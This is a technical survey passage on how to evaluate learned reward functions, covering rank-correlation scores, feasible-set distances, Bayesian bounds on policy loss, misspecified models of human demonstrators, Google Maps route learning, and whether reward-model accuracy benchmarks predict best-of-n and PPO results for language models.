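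A drawback is that every pair counts equally. With one trajectory each to L, R and U, a reward that swaps L and R in the ranking reverses one of the three pairs, and so does a reward that swaps R and U. Both score 0.33, although their policy losses and worst-case regrets differ greatly. It can help to also rank probability distributions over trajectories. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car can drive safely, crash or stay parked. Whether staying parked is better than a 10% chance of crashing depends on how bad a crash is, so this comparison tests the size of the crash penalty as well as its sign.

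Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this coefficient for their 2026 comparison of reward-writing methods, partly to avoid the work of finding optimal policies. They also argue that it shows how a reward ranks all the trajectories, while policy performance reflects only the ones at the top. In one version of their insulin task, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. When the model instead used the same description to label preferences, the reward their method learned from those labels scored 0.85. If there are no ties, these scores mean that the two rewards put about 64% and more than 90% of pairs in the right order.

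The coefficient's reliability depends on the trajectories used to compute it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. These trajectories include both good and poor behaviour, but may not include behaviour that exploits an error in the learned reward. If none of them visits a state that the learned reward overvalues, the learned reward can rank them all correctly and still lead to severe policy loss.

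In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) train reward models on a smooth version of the coefficient. They replace the right-or-wrong count for each pair with the hyperbolic tangent of the difference in return, so that gradient methods can optimise the objective. On three control tasks, their reward models matched or outperformed those trained with the usual loss. A model trained this way needs a separate set of trajectories for scoring, since it has already optimised the coefficient on its training pairs.

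### Methods that return a set of rewards

Some IRL methods return every reward consistent with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) calls a reward feasible if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it, and calls the set of all such rewards the feasible set. Researchers usually score these methods by the Hausdorff distance between the returned set and the true feasible set, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

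The distance between the sets must be measured in both directions because a method can return only feasible rewards and still miss others. Suppose the demonstrator goes to L and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a method returns only the reward (1, 0, 0) for L, R and U, the distance from its set to the feasible set is zero, because that reward is feasible. But (1, 1, 1) is also feasible, and it differs from (1, 0, 0) by 1 at both R and U. If the distance between rewards is their largest difference, the Hausdorff distance is therefore 1.

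Kim and colleagues' method learns a set of rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. They prove that the distance from this set to the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator, measured in that direction only, is at most a constant times the largest suboptimality of the optimal policy under any reward in the method's set. So if that suboptimality shrinks to zero, every reward the method returns is close to a feasible one.

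Hausdorff distances are common in theoretical work. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, uses them to prove lower bounds by constructing similar problems whose feasible sets are far apart. But a Hausdorff distance has the same faults as the distance between individual rewards that it is built on. We can also infer little about regret even from a perfect score, because the feasible set always contains the all-zero reward, and in the L/R/U example it contains both the true reward and the one that swaps R and U.

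Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use a stricter comparison. They generate feasible rewards from a value V for each state and a non-negative penalty for each action the demonstrator never takes. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the reward for an action is V(s) minus the expected V of the next state, minus any penalty. This guarantees that the demonstrator is optimal. A learning method has to estimate the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's choices, so it produces a slightly different reward from the same V and penalties.

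Each choice of V and penalties produces two rewards, one in each set, and their measure is the largest discrepancy between any such pair. It is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance, which matches each reward to the nearest one in the other set. To compare two rewards, they take a fixed policy and calculate the difference between its values under each reward. They average this difference over the states the policy visits at each time step, then take the largest average.

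A small discrepancy for one good policy isn't enough to guarantee low regret, because the learned reward could still overrate some other policy. Zhao and colleagues add the condition that the learned reward never exceeds the true one. Let π be the best policy for the true reward, and suppose its values under the two rewards differ by at most ε. Let π̂ be the best policy for the learned reward, and write J and Ĵ for values under the true and learned rewards. Then

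J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − ε,

so the policy loss is at most ε. The first inequality holds because the learned reward never exceeds the true one, and the second because π̂ is optimal for the learned reward. The condition rules out errors like the Mirage reward, where a state looks better than it is. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm meets it, with high probability, by lowering its reward estimates where data is scarce.

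## What do these tests say about tasks with real people?

Nearly all the scores so far require the true reward, and nobody knows a real person's true reward. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that people's answers may be biased too, and an experimenter with the wrong theory of those biases wouldn't find out that it was wrong. Researchers can still estimate from the demonstrations how large the policy loss might be, or measure something else, such as how well a learned reward predicts what people do next.

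### Bounding the loss without the true reward

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a probable upper limit on policy loss. One of their examples is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the limit is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before it touches anyone. The calculation goes like this:

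1. Choose a policy to assess. It can come from an IRL method or from anywhere else.
2. Draw a large sample of rewards from the posterior, using a version of Ramachandran and Amir's method, which assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Each reward is a weighted sum of features. The absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, which fixes the scale.
3. For each sampled reward, find the best achievable value and subtract the value of the chosen policy. This is what the EVD would be if that reward were the true one.
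4. Sort these losses and find a high percentile, such as the 95th. People in finance call this the value at risk.
5. Move a little further up the list to allow for the limited size of the sample.

For the last step, with N samples, the percentile written as a fraction α, and 95% confidence, they take the loss in position

Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½,

rounded up. With 1,000 samples and the 95th percentile, this is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. With 100 samples and the 99th percentile, it would be the 101st, so the sample is too small. The formula also treats the samples as independent. In this kind of sampling, each reward is usually a small change to the one before, so a reliable bound needs more samples than the formula suggests.

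Choosing the 95th percentile leaves a 5% probability, according to the posterior, that the loss is higher. The 95% confidence level is separate and concerns whether that percentile was estimated accurately from the sample. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more accurate but does not reduce the 5% probability.

A simpler bound on the policy loss doesn't require a posterior. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value depends only on its feature counts, the expected discounted number of times each feature occurs. The worst possible reward puts all its weight on the feature whose count differs most between the demonstrator and the policy. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy loss can't exceed this difference. But the demonstrations may make this worst-case reward very unlikely.

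Brown and Niekum compared the bounds in a driving simulation, using a single demonstration of 100 steps. The demonstrator avoided other cars, stayed on the road and changed lanes at random. These are averages over 20 repetitions:

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
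| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The safe policy looks worst when judged by feature counts, because it spends much more time in one lane than the demonstrator did. The Bayesian bound ranks the three policies correctly, because a demonstrator who wanders between lanes but never hits anything provides evidence that avoiding collisions matters more than lane choice.

They also tested the Bayesian bound in 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds with eight types of terrain. With one demonstration, the bound for an older IRL method's policy averaged 0.94. It fell to 0.25 with five demonstrations and 0.13 with nine, and in 98% of cases it was at least as high as the true loss. An earlier theoretical bound for the same policy gave 143, 64 and 48. These values give no information, because the rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy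 can lose more than 10. It would take 23,146 demonstrations for the earlier bound to reach 0.94.

The bound is useful for deciding whether a policy is safe to use on present evidence, but even the best policy can have a high bound. In the 8 × 8 grids of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. The truly optimal policy averaged −4.1 over the worst tenth of the rewards in the posterior, while a policy designed to be cautious averaged 62.1. The optimal policy scored lower because it didn't avoid cells whose rewards were still uncertain.

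*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) applies such bounds to people playing Atari games, where the game's score can serve as the true reward. It compares four human demonstrations of Beam Rider: a good one, a bad one, one in which the player sought out enemy bullets, and one in which the player moved and fired but tried not to hit anything. The bounds ranked all four correctly. The last is the most impressive because that demonstration looks like an attempt to play.

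### Choosing demonstrations and deciding when to stop

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar posterior distribution of regret to decide which demonstrations to request. As before, the target is a regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In other words, Brown and Niekum's percentile, taken at 1 − δ, must be at most ε.

To choose where the next demonstration should start, the paper's method does the following:

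1. It draws samples of the optimal action values, Q⋆, from the posterior.
2. Under each sample, it works out how much better every action is than the apprentice's choice in the same state. It sorts the answers into three classes: no better, better by less than ε(1 − γ), and better by at least that much.
3. It simulates demonstrations from each possible starting state and estimates how much information they would provide about these classes.
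4. It requests a demonstration from the most informative state.

The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because an agent that loses less than this at every step loses less than ε in total.

The classes leave out differences that don't affect the apprentice's decisions. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the only alternative is worth 1. Finding out whether it's 5 or 7 wouldn't change the policy, but a 2009 method that looks for uncertainty about the demonstrator's action probabilities might request a demonstration there anyway. A 2018 method requests demonstrations from the state with the highest value at risk. The paper's objection is that the regret from a state may come from a mistake further along, where a demonstration would be more useful.

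The paper also proves that the expected number of requests is finite. This follows because the initial uncertainty is limited and, until the target is met, a demonstration from at least one state will provide at least a certain amount of information. For the 10 × 10 grid with ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion requests. The paper's best method needed no more than 50, so the bound is too loose to help plan how many demonstrations to collect.

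The method as described requests demonstrations until a fixed budget runs out, but it could also stop once it meets the target. Checking the target after every request doesn't invalidate the probabilities if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are correct.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

This condition is easy to meet in simulations. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the range that their prior treats as uniform. The PAC paper drew its random rewards from its method's own prior and gave the method the demonstrator's β. If the prior and the model of the demonstrator both match the simulation, an exact posterior is automatically calibrated, so across many simulated worlds the true loss exceeds the posterior's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Good coverage in these tests is therefore evidence that the computation works, but hardly any evidence that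 the bound would hold for people.

Approximating the posterior can also cause errors. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares its own method, QVIRL, with an older one, AVRIL. Both use approximation to handle larger tasks. In 100 random gridworlds where the model of the demonstrator was correct, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a cell 90% of the time, but AVRIL's did so only 52% of the time. A bound based on AVRIL's posterior could easily be too low.

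In one test, Brown and Niekum used a demonstrator who didn't fit their method's model of behaviour, taking an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. When they set β to 50, which means nearly perfect behaviour, the bound was often below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were tighter than the one from feature counts. Brown and Niekum leave open how to choose β for a particular person.

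Noise is a fairly mild problem compared with a systematic bias. Suppose a person at a fork can collect a reward of 1 after one step or a reward of r after five, and the episode then ends. The true r is 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.9 and the far one 1.77. But the person is short-sighted, and chooses as if the discount factor were lower. A method that knows β and the near reward, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, would infer the following from a large number of choices:

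| Person's discount factor | Inferred r | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2.34 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

With more demonstrations, the posterior concentrates on the inferred value, so the Bayesian bound on policy loss approaches zero in every row. In the last two rows, the apprentice still takes the wrong path every time, so extra data lowers the bound without correcting the error.

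The error in r grows steadily, while the policy loss stays at zero until the inferred r falls below 1.52 and then jumps. Across many worlds with goals at different distances, the loss would jump at different points, so the average loss would rise more gradually.

Chan and colleagues measured the effect of such biases. They generated 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. Some of their simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, some were too optimistic and some overestimated their control over random events. They scored each posterior by its log loss, −log P(true reward | demonstrations), which is low if the posterior gives the true reward a high probability. Treating a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational could give a worse score than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior.

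A method that assumed the right type of bias often scored much better, even if it assumed the wrong strength. A method that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed none.

A demonstrator's bias can even help the method infer the reward, if the method models that bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues gave the method the correct number of steps the driver planned ahead. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four rewards, and the log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 for guessing. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690, because this driver would go off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed.

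They also ran a second IRL method on the same drivers and scored both the learned weights and the resulting behaviour:

| Steps planned ahead | Similarity of learned and true weights | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most accurate weights didn't produce the best driving, and weights that were mostly wrong still produced fairly good driving.

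### How fast does the error grow?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. The pessimistic answer applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model, but whose reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, and they consider it unlikely to arise in practice.

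The optimistic answer requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the demonstrator's, so the bound tightens as the model improves.

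They also bound the divergence for particular biases. When the discount factor is wrong, the bound is proportional to the error, but the constant is large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 9.1. For comparison, a demonstrator who always takes the same action diverges by only 1.6 from a model that gives all five equal probability.

In their simulations, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. Some simulations used gridworlds that had a fork like the one above, a reward of 1 at a waypoint and an unknown larger reward at the goal. Others used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the unknown parameter was the pad's position.

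To test human behaviour, the researchers collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, so they crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a model of a near-optimal player and mixed in the human policy in increasing proportions. The reward error fell as the human policy's share increased, with no sign that a small remaining mismatch could ruin the inference. This result is encouraging, but the test had only one unknown parameter and used a single policy to represent all ten people.

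Hong and colleagues measured the error in the parameters instead of policy loss because they wanted a result that didn't depend on the world where someone later uses the reward, and some worlds greatly amplify small errors. Their results therefore don't establish how fast policy loss grows.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the numerical distance between rewards, and to Hong and colleagues' assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. Using a STARC distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, they prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards, where opposite rewards are at 180.

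The two-room example shows how this can happen. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends on the right. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 and the method assumes 0.91. The method might return the true reward shaped with a potential of 1,000 on the left, because this shaping doesn't change behaviour when the discount factor is 0.91. For an agent that plans with 0.9, the shaping doesn't fully cancel and leaves an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends on the left, so the agent goes left, stays there and earns no true reward. If the two discount factors were closer, a larger potential would have the same effect.

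This also explains how both papers can be right. Hong and colleagues' experiments have one unknown number, which rules out shaping. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, but they acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. For example, a method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to return a potential of 1,000.

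A similar result has been proved for small changes in the observed behaviour. If a person barely prefers one option to another, a tiny change in how often they choose each can reverse the inferred preference. The reversed reward is then as far from the true one as a STARC distance allows, and its normalised regret can be high. But the raw policy loss is tiny, because the two options are worth almost the same to the person.

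A wrong β is harmless in their analysis. Doubling β and halving the reward gives the same behaviour, so the mistake affects only the scale of the learned reward. Villin and colleagues find something similar for demonstrators who get a bonus for randomness. Their bound on the demonstrator's suboptimality grows with the square of the mismatch, so the bound for a 20% error in the assumed randomness is four times the bound for a 10% error. These results are consistent with Brown and Niekum's trouble with a β of 50. Brown and Niekum's method fixes the scale of the reward, so rescaling can't compensate for a wrong β, and their demonstrator wasn't Boltzmann-rational at any β.

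People may also choose from fewer options than the method assumes, for example because they don't know about a road. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which this kind of mistaken assumption was sometimes catastrophic.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to reduce such errors: adding known biases to the model by hand, or learning the model from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's whole planning procedure with a neural network. Learning the procedure could give better rewards than wrongly assuming one, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with a learned one was much larger than the gain. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to work out both a person's reward and their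 biases from the same behaviour. For example, a person who always takes the near reward at the fork may be short-sighted, or may just not want the far one very much.

### What researchers measure on real behaviour

With real data, researchers usually hold back some of the demonstrations and check how well the learned reward predicts them. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, did this on a road network with 200 million states. They used two weeks of trips by people navigating with the app. They removed unusually long trips and trips with loops or poor GPS signals, then split the rest by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for testing.

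They used three scores. Exact match is the share of trips where the best route under the learned reward is precisely the one the person took. Overlap is the number of road segments that the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the person's route was according to the model, so lower is better. These are driving results for nine cities:

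| Reward | Exact match | Overlap | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.74% | 68.23% | not given |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.52% | 69.65% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.26% | 69.55% | 3.59 |
| A separate value for each road segment | 49.26% | 70.95% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus segment values | 50.30% | 70.86% | 2.88 |

All the learned rewards in the table come from the paper's own IRL method. This method models a traveller who considers many routes for the next few turns and assumes the best route after that.

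Worldwide, the last reward matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned one. The paper reports this as a 15.9% relative improvement. In the nine cities, the improvement for scooters and other two-wheelers was 24.1%. Google Maps uses the learned rewards to answer routing requests.

The choice of IRL method mattered much less than the choice of reward model. With the best reward model, the paper's method matched 50.30% of car trips, maximum entropy IRL 50.07%, and a version of Bayesian IRL 49.88%. The paper calls its method's lead statistically significant, but it uses a p-value threshold of 0.122, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. An older method that assumes people take the single best route did worse, at 46.82%.

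The scores can also disagree. Segment values alone gave 3 percentage points more exact matches than the neural network, but a far worse likelihood. Part of the reason may be the scale of the reward, which affects how much probability the model gives to the best route but not which route is best. Likelihood also penalises a model heavily for giving a very low probability to a route that someone took, whereas the exact-match score counts every miss equally.

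These are sensible tests for suggesting routes to similar people on the same roads, but they are less suitable as substitutes for policy loss. Exact match, like counting matching actions, treats a wrong side street the same as an extra hour's driving, and overlap only partly fixes this. If a driver took a bad route because they didn't know a better one, a method that finds the better one is also scored as a miss. A score of 100% is also unachievable. If 60% of drivers between two places take one route and 40% take another, a single suggestion can match at most 60% of them. The drivers were also using navigation, so some of the agreement may come from their following the app's directions.

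One of the paper's examples shows how a reward can predict well and still misdescribe what people want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the baseline sent people on a long, narrow detour. The segment values corrected this by giving the gated road a large positive reward, which offset the map error rather than reflecting a preference for the gate. If someone fixed the map and kept the reward, the app would probably send too many people down that road.

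Testing on later dates doesn't reveal such errors, because the map stays the same. Barnes and colleagues also tested rewards learned in one region on other regions, which is closer to a transfer test, and the rewards did worse there. They attribute this to local preferences, but local errors in the map data could have a similar effect. They acknowledge that even after careful filtering, some learned rewards won't reflect what travellers want.

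Held-out likelihood can miss a wrong model of the demonstrator too. At the fork, a person with a discount factor of 0.6 and a true r of 3 makes each choice with the same probability as someone with a discount factor of 0.9 and an r of 0.90, so no number of held-out choices there could distinguish the two. But if the same reward were two steps away instead of five, the method would infer an r of 1.70. No single value of r fits both forks, so demonstrations from varied situations can expose the mistake.

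Experimenters can still measure policy loss with real people if they set the task, as in Levine and colleagues' test with human drivers. This works only for goals that someone can specify in advance.

### Do gridworld rankings carry over?

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the same methods on tasks of very different sizes. The smallest tasks are 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, where each method got five demonstrations of five steps. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the optimal one. ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the exact posterior, scored 75.4, QVIRL scored 70.8, and AVRIL scored −22.2. A more cautious policy from AVRIL's posterior scored 36.7.

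The next two tasks are Lunar Lander and a highway driving simulation. QVIRL again did best when there were few demonstrations, and its results varied less between runs. But every method, including AVRIL, reached the demonstrator's level with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 on the highway. QVIRL still ranked above AVRIL, as it had in the gridworlds, but the huge gap between them mostly disappeared. This makes sense because each gridworld cell has an independent reward and most cells never appear in the demonstrations, whereas in the larger tasks a method can generalise from one situation to similar ones.

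The largest tasks are two Atari games, where the methods see only the pixels on the screen. The paper also tests IQ-Learn, which learns action values directly, and behaviour cloning, which just copies actions. Each method got 20 demonstrations:

| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
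| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL beat AVRIL in both games, though the difference in Space Invaders is about the size of one standard error. AVRIL also scored higher than behaviour cloning there, even though it did worse than random in the gridworlds. IQ-Learn had the highest average score in both games, but the paper gives no gridworld scores for it or for behaviour cloning. QVIRL and AVRIL are therefore the only scalable methods whose ranking we can follow from the smallest tasks to the largest.

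The Atari results also show that a high held-out likelihood doesn't guarantee good play. In this table, higher likelihoods are better. In Pong, AVRIL predicted the demonstrator's actions better than IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning did, but it was the only method that played badly. In Space Invaders, likelihood and playing performance nearly agreed. The log-likelihoods aren't perfectly comparable, because QVIRL's allows for uncertainty about the action values and the others don't.

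The benefit of choosing demonstrations also carried over. In the gridworlds, QVIRL learned almost as much from the demonstrations it requested as ValueWalk did, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL did much better with chosen starting states than with random ones, whether it chose them for information about the reward or for a high value at risk.

The gridworld and Atari demonstrators were simulated and Boltzmann-rational, as QVIRL assumes, so a ranking that holds on a larger task may still not hold with people. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compared human and simulated demonstrations on two tasks with a robot hand, opening a door and using a hammer. The methods in this study resemble adversarial IRL, but they vary the formula that turns the distinguishing network's output into a reward. The formula from adversarial IRL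 worked best with simulated demonstrations, but a different one worked better with human demonstrations. Measures that stop the network from fitting the data too closely also helped more with human demonstrations. One difference between the two kinds of demonstration is that people may do different things in the same situation. The study concludes that findings from simulated demonstrations might not hold for human ones.

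## Do accuracy scores for language reward models predict the trained model's performance?

Developers of language models face the same problem as someone learning from a real driver. They want responses that people prefer, but nobody can write that preference down as a reward function. Instead, they train a reward model on human comparisons. People say which of two responses to a prompt is better, and the reward model learns to give that response a higher score. The usual assumption is that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x with probability

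exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ).

This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and only two options. It also leaves the reward ambiguous, as reward shaping does, because adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any preference.

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. In policy-gradient training, the language model repeatedly generates responses, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts it to make responses with above-average scores more likely. Developers usually test a reward model for either use by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the highest score.

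To test whether accuracy predicts performance, researchers need a true reward. They often use a second reward model, usually a strong one, as a substitute. They use its scores to label the better response in each comparison and to evaluate the final policy, but they train the policy only on the reward model being tested.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues made ten reward models from the same Llama model and preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gives 90 pairs.

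Write J for average true reward, π₀ for the starting model, π for the model optimised for the learned reward, and π⋆ for the model optimised for the true reward with the same settings. Their measure of regret, the normalised drop ratio, is

( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π⋆) − J(π₀) ).

A higher ratio means less regret, despite the name. It is 1 if the learned reward works as well as the true one, 0 if it brings no improvement, and negative if it makes the model worse. Unlike policy loss, it doesn't require the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for a language model.

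The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n, with n = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO. For the policy from the most accurate reward model, the average of 1/rank, where rank 1 is the best of the nine, was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Picking at random would give 0.31. So accuracy helps predict performance, but the most accurate reward model often isn't the best one to train on.

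These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts performance, because flipping labels produces reward models of very different quality. In another experiment, the ten reward models were trained on different amounts of clean data, and the correlation for best-of-n was much lower than for reward models built from language models of different sizes. Wen and colleagues suggest that it was lower because the ten models were too similar in accuracy.

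How well accuracy predicts performance also depends on which responses the test compares. The most predictive comparisons for best-of-n were between a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they were between a very good response and a middling one, presumably because PPO changes the model more, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. Taking the test responses from the model that would later be optimised lowered the correlation to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it to 0.65 for PPO.

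As the researchers paraphrased more of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and the trained model's performance fell steadily for PPO, but fell less for best-of-n. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

The correlation also depends on the optimiser's settings. For PPO, adding a moderate penalty for drifting away from the starting model raised it from 0.48 to 0.67. Part of that difference may be chance, because the main experiment also used no penalty and gave 0.61.

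### What accuracy should predict if errors were random

Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Wen and colleagues ask how much true reward a policy gains for each unit of learned reward. Call this share d, and the accuracy a. They calculate the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form:

d = sin²( 180° × (a − ½) ).

With 75% accuracy, half of the apparent improvement is real. With 90% accuracy it's 90%, and with 60% accuracy only 10%.

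Several of the reward models were far from this curve. The true reward hardly fell with one stand-in as best-of-n became more selective, but with another it eventually fell for nearly every learned reward, including some with similar accuracy. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, because a higher learned reward would still mean a higher true reward on average. The reward models must have systematically overrated some kinds of response, and accuracy doesn't measure how badly a policy can exploit those errors.

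### Best-of-n is easier to predict than training

Tasks don't need a stand-in for the true reward if a program can check their answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mostly used such tasks to validate *RewardBench 2*, their benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to each of a range of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following prompts. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with performance on these prompts. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar pattern for code and maths. But Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses. Stronger models got more of their 16 responses right, which left the reward models less to choose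 between.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model, a version of Tulu, with PPO. Its average score before training was 54.1. Here are five of the results:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, matching prompts | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, matching prompts, higher learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
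| Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama reward model had the highest benchmark score and the best result in best-of-n selection, but PPO training with it barely improved the language model. Across all 17 reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and performance is 0.79 for best-of-n and −0.04 for PPO. The nine decent reward models that matched the language model in lineage and prompts had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7.

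Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks. They conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model itself.

One reason for the difference is that best-of-n selects from responses the starting model already writes, while PPO leads the model to write new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a toy task where the true reward is known and an action is a point in a square. The reward model was accurate for the starting policy's actions, but its accuracy fell quickly as training changed the policy, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model for the current policy's actions fixed this, and three rounds of retraining produced a nearly optimal policy.

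### A perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model that stays accurate may still not be useful for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them. If the responses that a language model usually writes all get nearly the same score, the training signal is weak.

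For example, suppose a reward model correctly ranks three responses and scores them 0.9, 0.8 and −1. If one language model writes the first two equally often, the variance of its scores is 0.0025. If another writes the last two equally often, the variance is 0.81. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement, and this limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Other things being equal, the limit is about seven times higher for the first language model, although the reward model is the same and makes no ranking errors.

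"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that a language model can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one, and that the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another. In the paper's experiments, training on a learned reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the learned reward's scores varied more.

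### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which errors in a reward model actually matter for policy-gradient training. One of their examples has a single prompt and five possible responses:

| Response | Initial probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 |
| Three bad ones | 15% each | −1 |

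The average reward is 0. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each response has its own parameter, which raises that response's probability relative to the others. The parameter changes at a rate of

probability × (reward − average reward).

With the true reward, the rate is 0.05 for the best response and 0.4 for the mediocre one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the best response at first becomes less likely, even though it has the highest reward. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and then takes a long time to shift away from it.

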